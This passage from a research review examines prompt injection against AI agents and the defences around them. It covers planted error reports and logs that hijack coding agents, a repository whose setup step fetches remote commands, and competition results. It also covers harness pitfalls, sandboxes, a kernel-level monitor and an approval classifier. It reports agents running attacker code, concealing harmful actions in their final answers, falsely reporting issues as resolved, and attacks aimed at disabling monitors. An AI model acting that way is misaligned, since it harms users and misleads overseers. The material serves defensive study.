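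Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied how much rechecking helps in such cases. They altered successful tool results in data-analysis tasks but left the underlying tables intact, which lowered the success rates of agents in three frameworks by 26 to 39 percentage points. In one controlled experiment, agents reviewed each of 24 tasks twice, starting from earlier work that contained false evidence. When the new evidence was correct, 47 of the 48 reviews gave the right answer, but none did when the new evidence was false too. Calling the same passkey tool again would give the agent more false evidence, because the tool would return John's passkey again.

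### The cost of blocking instructions

For exceptions, a judge that reads the text has a much better chance of catching injections, but it also has to let useful errors through. Felendler and colleagues give no rate of false alarms, but a survey by Xu and Wu suggests that it could be a problem. Of the 3,001 error messages they collected from 150 widely used MCP servers, 949 advised the caller on what to do next. A judge that blocked every error containing an instruction would stop almost a third of the messages, and would sometimes remove information the agent needed to recover.

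As a milder remedy, Xu and Wu gave each error to GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model they tested, with a one-sentence request to delete any advice and keep the cause. On the expired-login errors that suggested a terminal command, this brought recovery back up from 45% to 82%. The filter removed the advice from 752 of 764 real messages in the survey, but left the rest of the wording unchanged in only 548. Processing all 949 messages cost nine cents.

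For other failures, deletion can do harm. After hitting a rate limit, an agent recovered 88% of the time if the error named the call to repeat and 5% of the time if the error gave only the cause. Xu and Wu also tested the filter only on text that was not written to evade it.

Another option is to leave less room for free text. Felendler and colleagues recommend structured exceptions, and *ToolHazard* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that injected instructions succeeded substantially more often in free-form tool output than in JSON or YAML, which have labeled fields. Labeling a field does not make its text safe, so the larger benefit probably comes from leaving out text written by outsiders. In the expense example, the tool could report the type of failure and the record number without quoting the hotel's note. The model would still have the information it needed to rewrite the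 program. CaMeL, a defense that plans the program before any untrusted text arrives, withholds error text that derives from untrusted data.

Structured errors would close only the route through exceptions, leaving the note's other routes open.

### Later tests and adaptive attackers

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the four tests by December 2026. The closest work is a small pilot by Rai, who placed hostile text in tool results and compared single calls with programs using one model, Qwen3.8-27B. The attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with single calls and 9.3% of 108 runs with programs. The difference is about six runs, which could easily be chance, and the pilot had only six tasks. The pilot gives no sign that programs make agents easier to hijack through ordinary results. Rai reports no separate figure for errors, the channel that worried Felendler and colleagues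 most.

In a third version of the pilot, a small model first chose the tools for each task, about 2.4 on average, and the main model could use only those in its programs. No attack succeeded, mainly because the tools the attacker needed were usually missing. But the selection step could itself be manipulated. When a general-purpose language model selected the tools, a suitably worded description got one tool chosen in all 39 tasks. This attack uses the same channel as the first two attacks on the door database, but one step earlier.

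Rai also tested screening by a second model, which roughly halved the success rate of attacks in both designs and blocked none of 343 harmless calls. Felendler and colleagues, by contrast, report complete success for their defense. In both studies, the people who built the defense also wrote the attacks.

Felendler and colleagues say they did not test attackers who know about the defenses and adapt to them. Adapting has made a large difference in other studies. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard, a model trained to detect prompt injection, blocked every attack from a fixed set against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% succeeded after an automated search rewrote the attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including screening models, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.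 The original evaluations of most of the 12 defenses had reported attack success rates close to zero.

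## Coding agents misled by tool output: disclosed cases and measured rates

In June 2026, two security teams showed that widely used coding agents would run an attacker's code after reading an ordinary-looking error message. A coding agent reads a project's files, runs commands on the developer's machine, and chooses its next command partly based on the previous command's output. Each command is a very small program, so these cases are some of the closest public evidence on how tool results affect the longer programs that agents write.

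### A planted error report

Sentry collects error reports from running software. Developers connect coding agents to it through MCP so that the agents can look up a crash and fix its cause. Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, found an attack that uses this connection, named it "agentjacking", and described how it works in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026).

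The developer asks for something routine, such as fixing the project's unresolved Sentry issues. The agent queries Sentry and gets back a report that the attacker sent. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's key, which websites openly include in their code by design. The report includes advice that looks like Sentry's own guidance on resolving an error. The agent follows this advice and writes a command that runs a software package the attacker controls, with all of the developer's privileges. The attacker can then reach cloud keys, access tokens and the addresses of private code.

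This influence on code generation is harder to prevent than in the expense example, where an agent can ignore instructions in a hotel's note and still do its job. An agent repairing code has to use the contents of the error report. According to Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

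Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It is unclear what the 85% is a share of. Muncaster connects it with more than 100 real-world targets, while The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes it to controlled tests, and neither gives a rate for each agent. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with keys that an attacker could use to plant a report, though some may have no coding agent that reads Sentry.

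Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry instead added a filter that blocks one specific string, so a differently worded report would still get through. Its position is understandable, since a service that collects crash data from strangers' browsers can hardly know what a genuine error will contain. Sentry could mark which parts of a report came from outside, but that would help only if the model took the marks into account. Neither news account mentions a response from the companies that make the agents.

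In August, Tenet demonstrated the same pattern with two more services, Cloudflare and Datadog, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. In the Cloudflare case, a firewall blocked a hostile web request before it reached the website and copied its text into a log. The firewall was not meant to protect an agent reading that log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the logged text, pointed the organization's web domain at the attacker's, and reported the issue as resolved. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

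A new attack on Sentry went through two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a planted report and proposed the fake fix it contained as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. Orchestration programs that call other agents are exposed to the same attack, because the attacker's text reaches them looking like another agent's conclusion, with no sign that an outsider wrote it.

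### A repository that fetched its commands later

The other June disclosure came from 0DIN, a Mozilla team that collects reports of security flaws in generative AI. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to use the software. It gets an error message that the software must be initialized, with the command to do so.

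The agent runs that command, which starts a script from the repository. The script fetches a value from an internet record that the attacker controls and executes it as a command. This gives the attacker an interactive session on the developer's machine, while the terminal shows two lines of normal setup messages.

The demonstration combines two of the three effects. The error message influenced the agent's next command, which the agent more or less copied from it. Then a running program treated outside text as code, as line 7 of the expense program did with the hotel's note. The model wrote line 7 by mistake, and a better model might have avoided it, but here the attacker wrote the faulty script on purpose, so teaching the agent to write safer code would not prevent this attack.

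Hall and Engelbrecht say the repository contained no malicious code, which is true of the final command. That command existed only in the internet record, so scanning the repository would not have found it. But the line of script that fetched and ran it was in the repository. They call this line "the whole trick", and a careful reviewer could have objected to it without knowing what the record held.

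A human who followed the same setup notes would also have lost control of the machine, so this is partly the old problem of running untrusted software. An agent makes it worse because it treats the step as routine error recovery, and the developer may never look at the script. Fu and colleagues found that agents follow text far more readily when it explains why their last action failed, which suggests that the attack did not succeed by chance. However, Hall and Engelbrecht describe a single demonstration and give no success rate.

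They record no response from Anthropic. Neither does eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), which points to the company's existing guidance on isolating an agent's files and network access. A month before the demonstration, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) had explained why the company put more weight on limiting the damage an agent can do. Claude Code used to ask for permission at each turn, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up.

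That record of approvals also weakens the remedy that Hall and Engelbrecht propose. They want agents to show what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. Here, that display would have revealed the attack to a developer who read it. It would also have to show the exact text that later runs, because the attacker can change the internet record at any time. A script that fetches the value again after approval might receive a different command.

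### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Security researchers publish attacks that work, but measuring a success rate requires counting the failures too. The largest public count comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

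Each of the 41 scenarios began mid-conversation, with an innocent user request and one place where the attacker's text would appear. In the 15 coding scenarios, that place might be a comment in a file, a configuration file or the description of a proposed code change. Many of these scenarios used copies of real open-source projects, and the conversations came from real coding tools. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several rounds of tool calls. The harmful action was always close to the agent's task. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might be steered toward adding a backdoor.

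The attackers knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation up to that turn, the exact tool call they had to provoke, and the tools the agent had already used. They couldn't see the tools' full definitions or the models' names. They could read the agent's response, revise their text and start again, but they couldn't continue an attack over several turns.

One or two judges decided whether each attack had worked. One was a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the target action. The other scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack passed only if every score was above 7. One criterion was always that the answer concealed both the injection and the harmful action. Users tend to read only the final answer, so they may not notice an attack that leaves no sign there. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven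 used only the program, and two used only the final-answer judge.

| Setting | Scenarios | What the agents did | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Called tools for shopping, health care, finance or home automation | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Operated a screen with mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Ran commands and changed code in a software project | 2.51% |

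The rates exclude four trial scenarios run before the main rounds. Coding agents resisted attacks best, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because the coding conversations resembled the models' safety training more closely than the others. Attackers chose which scenarios and models to attack, and a handful of them produced a large share of the successes, so the rates partly depend on where the most skilled attackers spent their time.

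The differences between models were larger. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable. Attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 counted scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. Gemini's rate in computer-use scenarios was 16.2%, which accounted for much of its poor result, but it would have come last even without them. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on a hard science test, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

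Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. This is reasonable given what the attackers knew, since few real attackers can read the user's conversation. It is less convincing given the attackers' skill and effort, because someone with more than three weeks, or with software that searches for better wording, as in *AutoDojo*, might well exceed these rates.

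### How a harness can make an agent look safer

An evaluation harness is the software that sets up each test, runs the agent and scores the outcome. The competition's published details show how much a measured rate depends on choices made in the harness, even in a carefully run study.

The published rates count only attempts in which the agent takes the harmful action and its final answer hides the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the judge found that the final answer hid the attack in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the share hidden was only 23.7%, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The rate at which an agent adds a backdoor, whether or not it mentions doing so afterward, is therefore about twice the published rate for Gemini and four times the published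 rate for Opus. By this measure, Gemini's rate is about eight times that of Opus, instead of 17 times.

Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of about 272,000. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates use attempts, which is better for estimating how often an attack works, but a successful attack counts as a failure if its author didn't notice that it worked.

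A harness can also count a malfunction as resistance. In the competition, SecAlign 70B, a model Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, was unavailable for a while, and the count of successful attacks against it stopped rising. Dziemian and colleagues plot that count against the number of attempts, so the flat stretch suggests that some attempts made while the model was unavailable were counted as failed attacks. Likewise, some of the web applications that withstood Liu and colleagues' attacks were broken.

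An automated test could miss this kind of error, because a harness that looks only for harmful actions gives a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. The harness would catch most of these errors if it also recorded whether the attacker's text entered the model's context and checked that the agent completes the user's task when there is no attack. The competition's team avoided a similar mistake with three models that cannot process images by leaving them out of the computer-use scenarios, where they would have seemed impossible to attack.

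Attack results also vary by chance. Attacks that had already succeeded often failed when the team reran them against the same model. Repeats were more reliable against the Claude and GPT models, but even there the team reports only that at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time, a harness that tries it once will miss it half the time, while ten independent tries would all fail about once in a thousand.

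The choice of attacks probably affects the measured rate most. The team reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A company that tested a strong model with attacks collected on a weak one could easily measure a rate of zero, even though the strong model had known weaknesses.

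The reruns may also make newer models look more resistant than they are. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is probably a real improvement, but people had adapted their attacks to the older model during the competition, and nobody had done so for Gemini 3 Pro, which was added afterward.

### Zero percent and 80 percent for the same agent

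By August 2026, Anthropic had commissioned the vendor Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code running Opus 5 in Auto Mode, in which a safety classifier replaces the user's approval. The vendor ran 72 indirect-injection scenarios ten times each and found no successful attacks. Boris Cherny of Anthropic attributed the result to several layers of defense, including model training, probes on the input and a classifier that judges intent.

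Later that month, a security researcher attacked the same combination with a request to summarize a website and got the agent to run code in 60% to 80% of attempts. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes the sample as small, but a true rate near zero would be very unlikely to produce this result.

The two results are compatible because each applies only to the attacks that the testers used. Zero successes in 720 independent runs would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the runs were not fully independent, because each scenario appeared ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the sample behaves more like 72 runs, and the limit rises to about 4%. Even this higher limit applies only to attacks like those in the 72 scenarios. The researcher built an attack for this particular agent, which a fixed set of scenarios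 cannot cover.

Rates for coding agents range from zero to 90%, but the tests can all be correct because they measure different things. Tenet's 85% and nine out of ten are for an attack that its inventors had already refined, so they indicate how often a working attack succeeds. The competition's 2.51% includes the failed attempts of hundreds of people and indicates how hard it is to find a working attack.

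### Injected text on the live web

Tests present the agent with an attack every time, so they don't measure how often an agent meets one in ordinary use. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) investigated this in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, using a public archive of the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Tutorials and news articles also contain such phrases, so they reviewed the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two services that scan the internet by numerical address supplied about 3,300 more.

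Across all the sources, about 4,000 of these injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Most had little to do with stealing from an agent's user. Of the injections in the archive, site operators had placed 80.6% on their own sites, while commenters and other users had placed only 220, or 1.8%. Like the sender of a planted Sentry report, these users write into a service that someone else runs.

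The injections were also rarely effective. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarized web pages that contained them. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. A model can tell from the structure that these parts do not belong to the article. *ToolHazard* found a similar benefit from labeled fields.

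If a program that fetches web pages strips out the markup and prints everything that remains, it may print a hidden comment as ordinary text. Keeping only the visible text would remove most of the injections in this study before the model could read them, but it would not remove injections in visible product reviews or error messages.

The count is almost certainly too low. A search for known phrases finds only injections that use them, and the error in the 0DIN demonstration, which only recommended a setup command, would probably not have matched. The archive also leaves out email, support tickets, invoices and error logs, where an attacker can target a particular company. Khodayari and colleagues show that injections do occur on public pages but are rare and mostly crude, which is little evidence of what a coding agent will find in a project's error reports.

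### Low rates over many attempts

Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low success rate is a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability *p*, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
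|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 2.5% (coding scenarios) | 22.4% | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At the lowest success rate in the competition, an attacker would need 139 attempts for a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. A person could make that many attempts in a few days, and a script could make them much faster.

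Real attempts are not independent, however. If one attack in 200 always worked and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 0.5%, but repeating one attack chosen at random a thousand times would still have only a 0.5% chance of success. The competition shows some of this clustering, since every attempt on Opus 4.5 failed in 24 of the 37 scenarios. The table is therefore more accurate for an attacker who tries many different ideas than for one who repeats the same text. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the table suggests.

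If one agent at each of the 2,388 organizations in Tenet's count read a planted report, a 0.5% success rate would give about 12 successes on average, whether or not the agents' outcomes were independent. Independence would affect only how much the number varied around 12. If an attack worked on either nearly every agent or none, the number might be zero or thousands.

These calculations all assume that the input contains an attack. An agent reading random pages from the web archive would meet an injection about once in 124,000 pages. If it obeyed 0.5% of them, it would follow one about once in 25 million pages, usually with a result like a useless summary. The risk is far greater for an agent that reads a source anyone can write to, such as a queue of error reports, because the attacker chooses how many attempts to make.

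### What remains untested for longer programs

The disclosures and the competition provide good evidence that a tool result can change the next command a coding agent writes. They provide much less evidence about agents that write one program to handle dozens of results. None of the competition's three settings was designed to test such programs, and Rai's pilot was too small to settle whether they are safer than single calls.

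Per-attempt success rates don't directly apply to agents that write their own orchestration code. A longer program can keep most tool results out of the model's context, so fewer injections per result should succeed, except when an error carries the injected text into a regenerated program. But each success could do more harm, since one program can make many calls.

Scoring would also be harder. The competition used a program to check each agent's actions against a known pattern. An agent that generates code might put the harmful call in a branch that runs only when an expense exceeds some limit. If no expense in the test data exceeds that limit, a harness that checks only the calls made would record the run as safe. To catch this, the harness would have to inspect the generated code as well as its actions, or run it on data that reaches every branch.

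These rates barely cover code injection and value corruption, because the competitors tried to make a model follow their text and neither effect requires that. A false approval number would also meet the competition's concealment requirement without any effort from the attacker, because the agent would report that the employee was under the limit without detecting the error.

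## Programmatic tool calling and Code Mode: what a sandbox contains

Anthropic's programmatic tool calling and Cloudflare's Code Mode both run the longer programs that the competition didn't test. Each runs the program in a sandbox and returns only the program's output to the model. The sandbox limits the damage if the program runs hostile code, but it has to allow calls to the real tools the program needs.

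### One run of programmatic tool calling

The developer first marks which tools a program may call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a tool can accept direct calls from the model, calls from code, or both. For the travel-budget request, Claude writes a Python program that calls tools like ordinary functions. Anthropic runs the program in a container, a closed-off part of a machine with its own files and processes.

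When the program reaches `get_expenses`, it pauses. The developer's application receives a request with the tool's name, its arguments and a label showing that the call came from code. The application runs the tool on its own systems and sends back the result as text. The program stores that text in a variable and continues until it reaches another call. If no result arrives within about four minutes, the call fails with a timeout error.

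When the program finishes, Claude receives whatever it printed, along with any error output. In Anthropic's version of the travel-budget task, that is about 1 KB naming the two or three people who overspent, instead of 200 KB of expense data.

Because the application runs every tool itself, it can check each call before acting on it. For the expense task, it could reject a notification to anyone except the engineers' manager. If the developer builds an approval screen, the application could also ask a person to approve the call, as long as the answer came within four minutes. The application also needs to check the arguments itself, because Anthropic's strict schema enforcement does not work for calls from code.

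### When programs cost more

Anthropic has published results for more kinds of work since its first figures for research tasks. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, programmatic calling reduced billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On two web research benchmarks, it improved performance by 11% on average and used 24% fewer input tokens. In ordinary customer traffic, requests that offer 10 to 49 tools typically save 20% to 40%.

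Costs rose by about 8% on τ²-bench, which covers airline, retail and telecom tasks, and scores stayed the same. Each turn in these tasks needs only one or two sequential calls. Writing a script and starting a container add some cost, and the script saves little if the model has to read each result before choosing the next call.

The security benefit shrinks in the same cases. If Claude must read a customer's record to decide what to do next, the record enters its context whether or not a program fetched it. Adding up 2,000 expenses suits programmatic tool calling much better, because Claude needs only the totals.

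### What still reaches the model

Anthropic recommends programmatic calling for tasks where intermediate data should not influence Claude's reasoning. This reduces the data's influence on the code Claude writes, but the sandbox does not guarantee that reduction, because Claude decides what the program prints.

Two sample programs in Anthropic's documentation print outside text directly. One prints a file's contents, and the other prints up to ten error lines from a server log. Printing a log is risky, since Tenet's attack through Cloudflare's firewall also depended on an agent reading log entries.

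In the expense program, the manager needs the details but the model doesn't. Changing one line separates them:

```
12  notify_manager(over)
13  print(names_and_totals(over))      # no notes
```

The hotel's note now goes to the manager, and Claude sees only names and sums.

Error messages need the same care. In programmatic calling, a tool's error message goes to the program, which can catch the error and report only the type of failure. If the program doesn't catch it, the message can end up in the error output that Claude reads. Some Python errors also quote the value that caused them, so a note could reach Claude this way even if the expense tool worked correctly. Anthropic's timeout message is a safer example for developers to copy because it gives only the tool's name and the waiting time.

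Text can also reach the model later, through a saved file. Developers can reuse a container for up to 30 days, and its files remain between requests. If one program saves the hotel's note, another can print it days later. Using a new container for each task prevents this.

### Code Mode

Cloudflare's *Codemode* documents a similar design in JavaScript. The model gets a single tool for running code and a list of the functions, called bindings, that the code may call. The list is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared data types. The model writes a short function, and Cloudflare runs it in a new isolate, a separate instance of Chrome's JavaScript engine. When the function calls a binding, the developer's software outside the isolate runs the tool and returns the result to the function. When the function finishes, the model gets its return value, any error and any console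 output.

By default, code in the isolate cannot open network connections. The developer's software can hold the passwords and access keys and add them to requests that have left the isolate, so the program never has credentials to leak. If the expense program ran the hotel's note as JavaScript, the hostile code could not upload employee records to a website or steal the key to the expense system. It could still call `notify_manager`, because that binding needs no key from the program.

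In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta report that converting an MCP server to a TypeScript interface can cut token use by 81%. They also argue that bindings are easier to restrict than web requests. A filter on web requests has to account for every header and parameter that might matter, whereas a developer can write a binding that offers only the functions the agent needs. For example, the notification binding could have a fixed recipient and accept only employee numbers and totals. The hotel's text could then not get into the message, but the manager would no longer get the project details.

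The declared types give little protection against a bad result. Cloudflare's example of a generated description specifies the types a function accepts but gives its result type as `unknown`. Even if the description said that an approval number was a string, a string from the hotel would match that type.

In Cloudflare's introductory example, the program calls a tool to get the weather in London. If the returned string contains the word "sunny", the program emails it to a team. Anyone who controlled the weather text could decide whether the email went out and write part of it. This would be value corruption, and the network block would not prevent it because the email tool runs outside the isolate.

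Code Mode leaves out any tool that requires a person's approval. If the company required approval for notifications, the program could only return its list, and the model would request the notification in a separate, direct call. A person would then see the only step that affects anyone else. However, the list would first have to enter the model's context, along with any notes the program left in it.

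### Untrusted strings in a running program

Anthropic's documentation warns that tool results are strings that can contain code or commands. It tells developers to validate results from outside sources and to watch for code injection if anything runs those results as code. Its examples use a JSON parser, which turns text into lists and values without running it.

How much a sandbox helps depends on where the injected code runs. If the expense program passed the note to Python's `eval`, the injected code would run inside the container, with only the container's files and network access. The original line 7 put the note into a query and sent it to the company's database, which is outside the sandbox. The container could not have limited what that query did, so line 7 would still need its parameterized query.

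Developers can also run Claude's program directly inside their own application, without a sandbox. Anthropic lists the lack of isolation for untrusted code as a disadvantage of this approach. LangChain and Vanna ran generated code this way in 2023 and 2024.

### Containers, isolates and virtual machines

Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and the network. A flaw in the kernel might therefore let hostile code escape the container. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two stronger options. The first, gVisor, puts its own layer between the container and the kernel, which makes simple system requests about twice as slow and heavy file work up to 200 times slower. The second is a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

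Varda and colleagues say that a typical container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes of memory, while an isolate needs a few milliseconds and a few megabytes. They add that slow starts tempt developers to reuse containers for several tasks, which weakens security. Lightweight virtual machines come closer to isolates. Firecracker, for example, starts in under 125 milliseconds with a memory overhead below 5 megabytes, according to Anthropic's guide.

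Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which provides the isolates, than in hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare adds a second sandbox around its isolates and says it installs security patches within hours. A company that runs isolates on its own servers would have to do this work itself.

These differences all concern hostile code that tries to break out of the sandbox. Data can also leave without a breakout, as a disclosure about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, shows. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could reach only approved internet addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own. Instructions in a file led the agent to send the user's files through Anthropic's address to an attacker's account. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic concedes that the data got out even though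 the sandbox "worked perfectly".

Anthropic then changed the filter so that traffic to Anthropic's address must carry the virtual machine's own session token. It also concluded that approving an address approves every function available there. Approving a tool likewise approves everything it can do, so permission to call `notify_manager` covers every message the tool can send.

### Enforcement in the kernel

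*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a finer filter that takes into account what the user asked for. Argus checks the operations that an agent's programs request from the Linux kernel, and it requires no changes to the agent or the model.

Argus starts from the user's request. It accepts text as the request only if it came through a channel such as the command line or the terminal, so Argus cannot mistake a tool result for the request. A language model then lists the files and internet hosts that the request names and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards any entry that the user's exact words don't support. The agent may also work freely in its own folder and contact approved sites, such as a package registry.

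Argus pauses an operation before it takes effect if it can do harm beyond the task, for example by sending data over the network, changing files elsewhere or deleting files that already existed. If no rule permits the operation, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges whether the task needs it. Argus also tracks data from sensitive files across processes, so an attack cannot avoid the check by reading a password in one program and sending it from another.

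When Argus rejects an operation, it stops the program responsible but leaves the agent running. The agent sees that its command failed and can try another approach. This saves the user's work, but the injected text is still in the model's context when it writes the next command. Argus therefore ends the session after a set number of interventions, ten by default.

The researchers tested four models on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless tasks. They ran every scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one run.

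| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

The attack rates here exclude 15 scenarios in which the attacker tried to shut down the monitor. None of those attempts succeeded. Kashyap and colleagues publish a lower figure for GPT-5.1 with Argus, 38.9%. Their detailed results imply that this figure includes those 15 scenarios, while the other totals exclude them.

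Argus worked best when an attack needed an unusual operation. With GPT-5.1, the success rate of attacks that made the agent run a hostile command fell from 100% to zero. Attacks that used search results to redirect information still succeeded 80% of the time, because searching was also part of the agent's normal work. Of six more scenarios that targeted Argus's own rules, three succeeded against each of GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, both with and without Argus. Six scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but they give no reason to expect the main results to hold against an attacker who studies the system.

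Task completion fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. In the same tests on GPT-5.1, the plan-first defense CaMeL stopped slightly fewer attacks than Argus, and task completion with it was 77.0%.

The test agent worked by running shell commands, so these results don't show how Argus would handle a program that calls remote tools. Argus would detect such a program's connection to the company's tool server, but it evaluates the connection mainly by its destination, which is the same for a proper notification and an improper one. It also cannot link actions across agents that run as separate processes, which matters when orchestration code calls other agents. Kashyap and colleagues state that Argus's guarantees don't cover attacks made entirely of authorized operations.

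### The expense program inside each boundary

Suppose that the company runs the expense program in each of these environments, with the same tools:

| What the hotel's note does | Container | Isolate with bindings | Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs as code inside the program | Limits the code to the container's files and network | Blocks outside connections, but the code can call every binding | Holds unapproved connections and file changes |
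| Changes the database query at line 7 | No protection, since the database is outside | No protection, for the same reason | No protection if the database connection is approved |
| Leads the model to write an extra notification | No protection, since the tool is permitted | No protection, unless the binding limits recipients | No protection if the tool server is approved |
| Supplies a false approval number | No protection | No protection | No protection |

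A sandbox can't prevent misuse of the tools it lets a program reach, because misuse depends on why the program calls them. For example, a program should send a manager one notification when an employee overspends, but none when a hotel wants to send a message. Both calls use the same tool, and their arguments may look alike. Removing the tool would prevent the misuse, but the program could no longer do what the finance assistant asked.

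The company also can't fix the list of calls in advance for every task. In Anthropic's tutorial version of the budget task, a program looks up a custom budget only for people whose expenses exceed the standard one, so its lookups should depend on the expense data. A monitor that rejected every call influenced by a tool result would break this program.

Checks at the tool can still limit the possible harm. The application can allow only a preset recipient, cap the number of notifications and refuse free text, but none of these checks would catch the false approval number.

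### Approval classifiers and recommended isolation

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is meant to block tool calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares it with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests.

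That is strong evidence against relying on tired users, but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a safety organization, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks on coding sessions. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Auto mode also ignores any user rule that lets every Python program run without review. Such a rule would exempt all orchestration code from the classifier.

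In August 2026, wunderwuzzi reported limits of this classifier. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic replied that the classifier was working as designed. In the researcher's paraphrase, the company called it "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls it "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

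Sandboxes also need maintenance. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported weaknesses in the sandboxing of the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Cursor patched a flaw in version 3.0.0, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid a bounty. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but rated them less severe because the flaws were hard to exploit, and it did not patch them.

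For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and, Anthropic says, every script or program they start, but file tools and MCP servers run outside it. wunderwuzzi also recommends isolating agents, monitoring them, restricting their outgoing connections and keeping home folders, SSH keys and cloud credentials out of their reach.

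Anthropic also advises giving the agent only the folders it needs, read-only where possible, and keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox. A company that follows all of this advice still has to choose which connections to allow, because the agent can send anything it can read to any allowed address.

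## Claude Code's dynamic workflows: schema checks and separated agents

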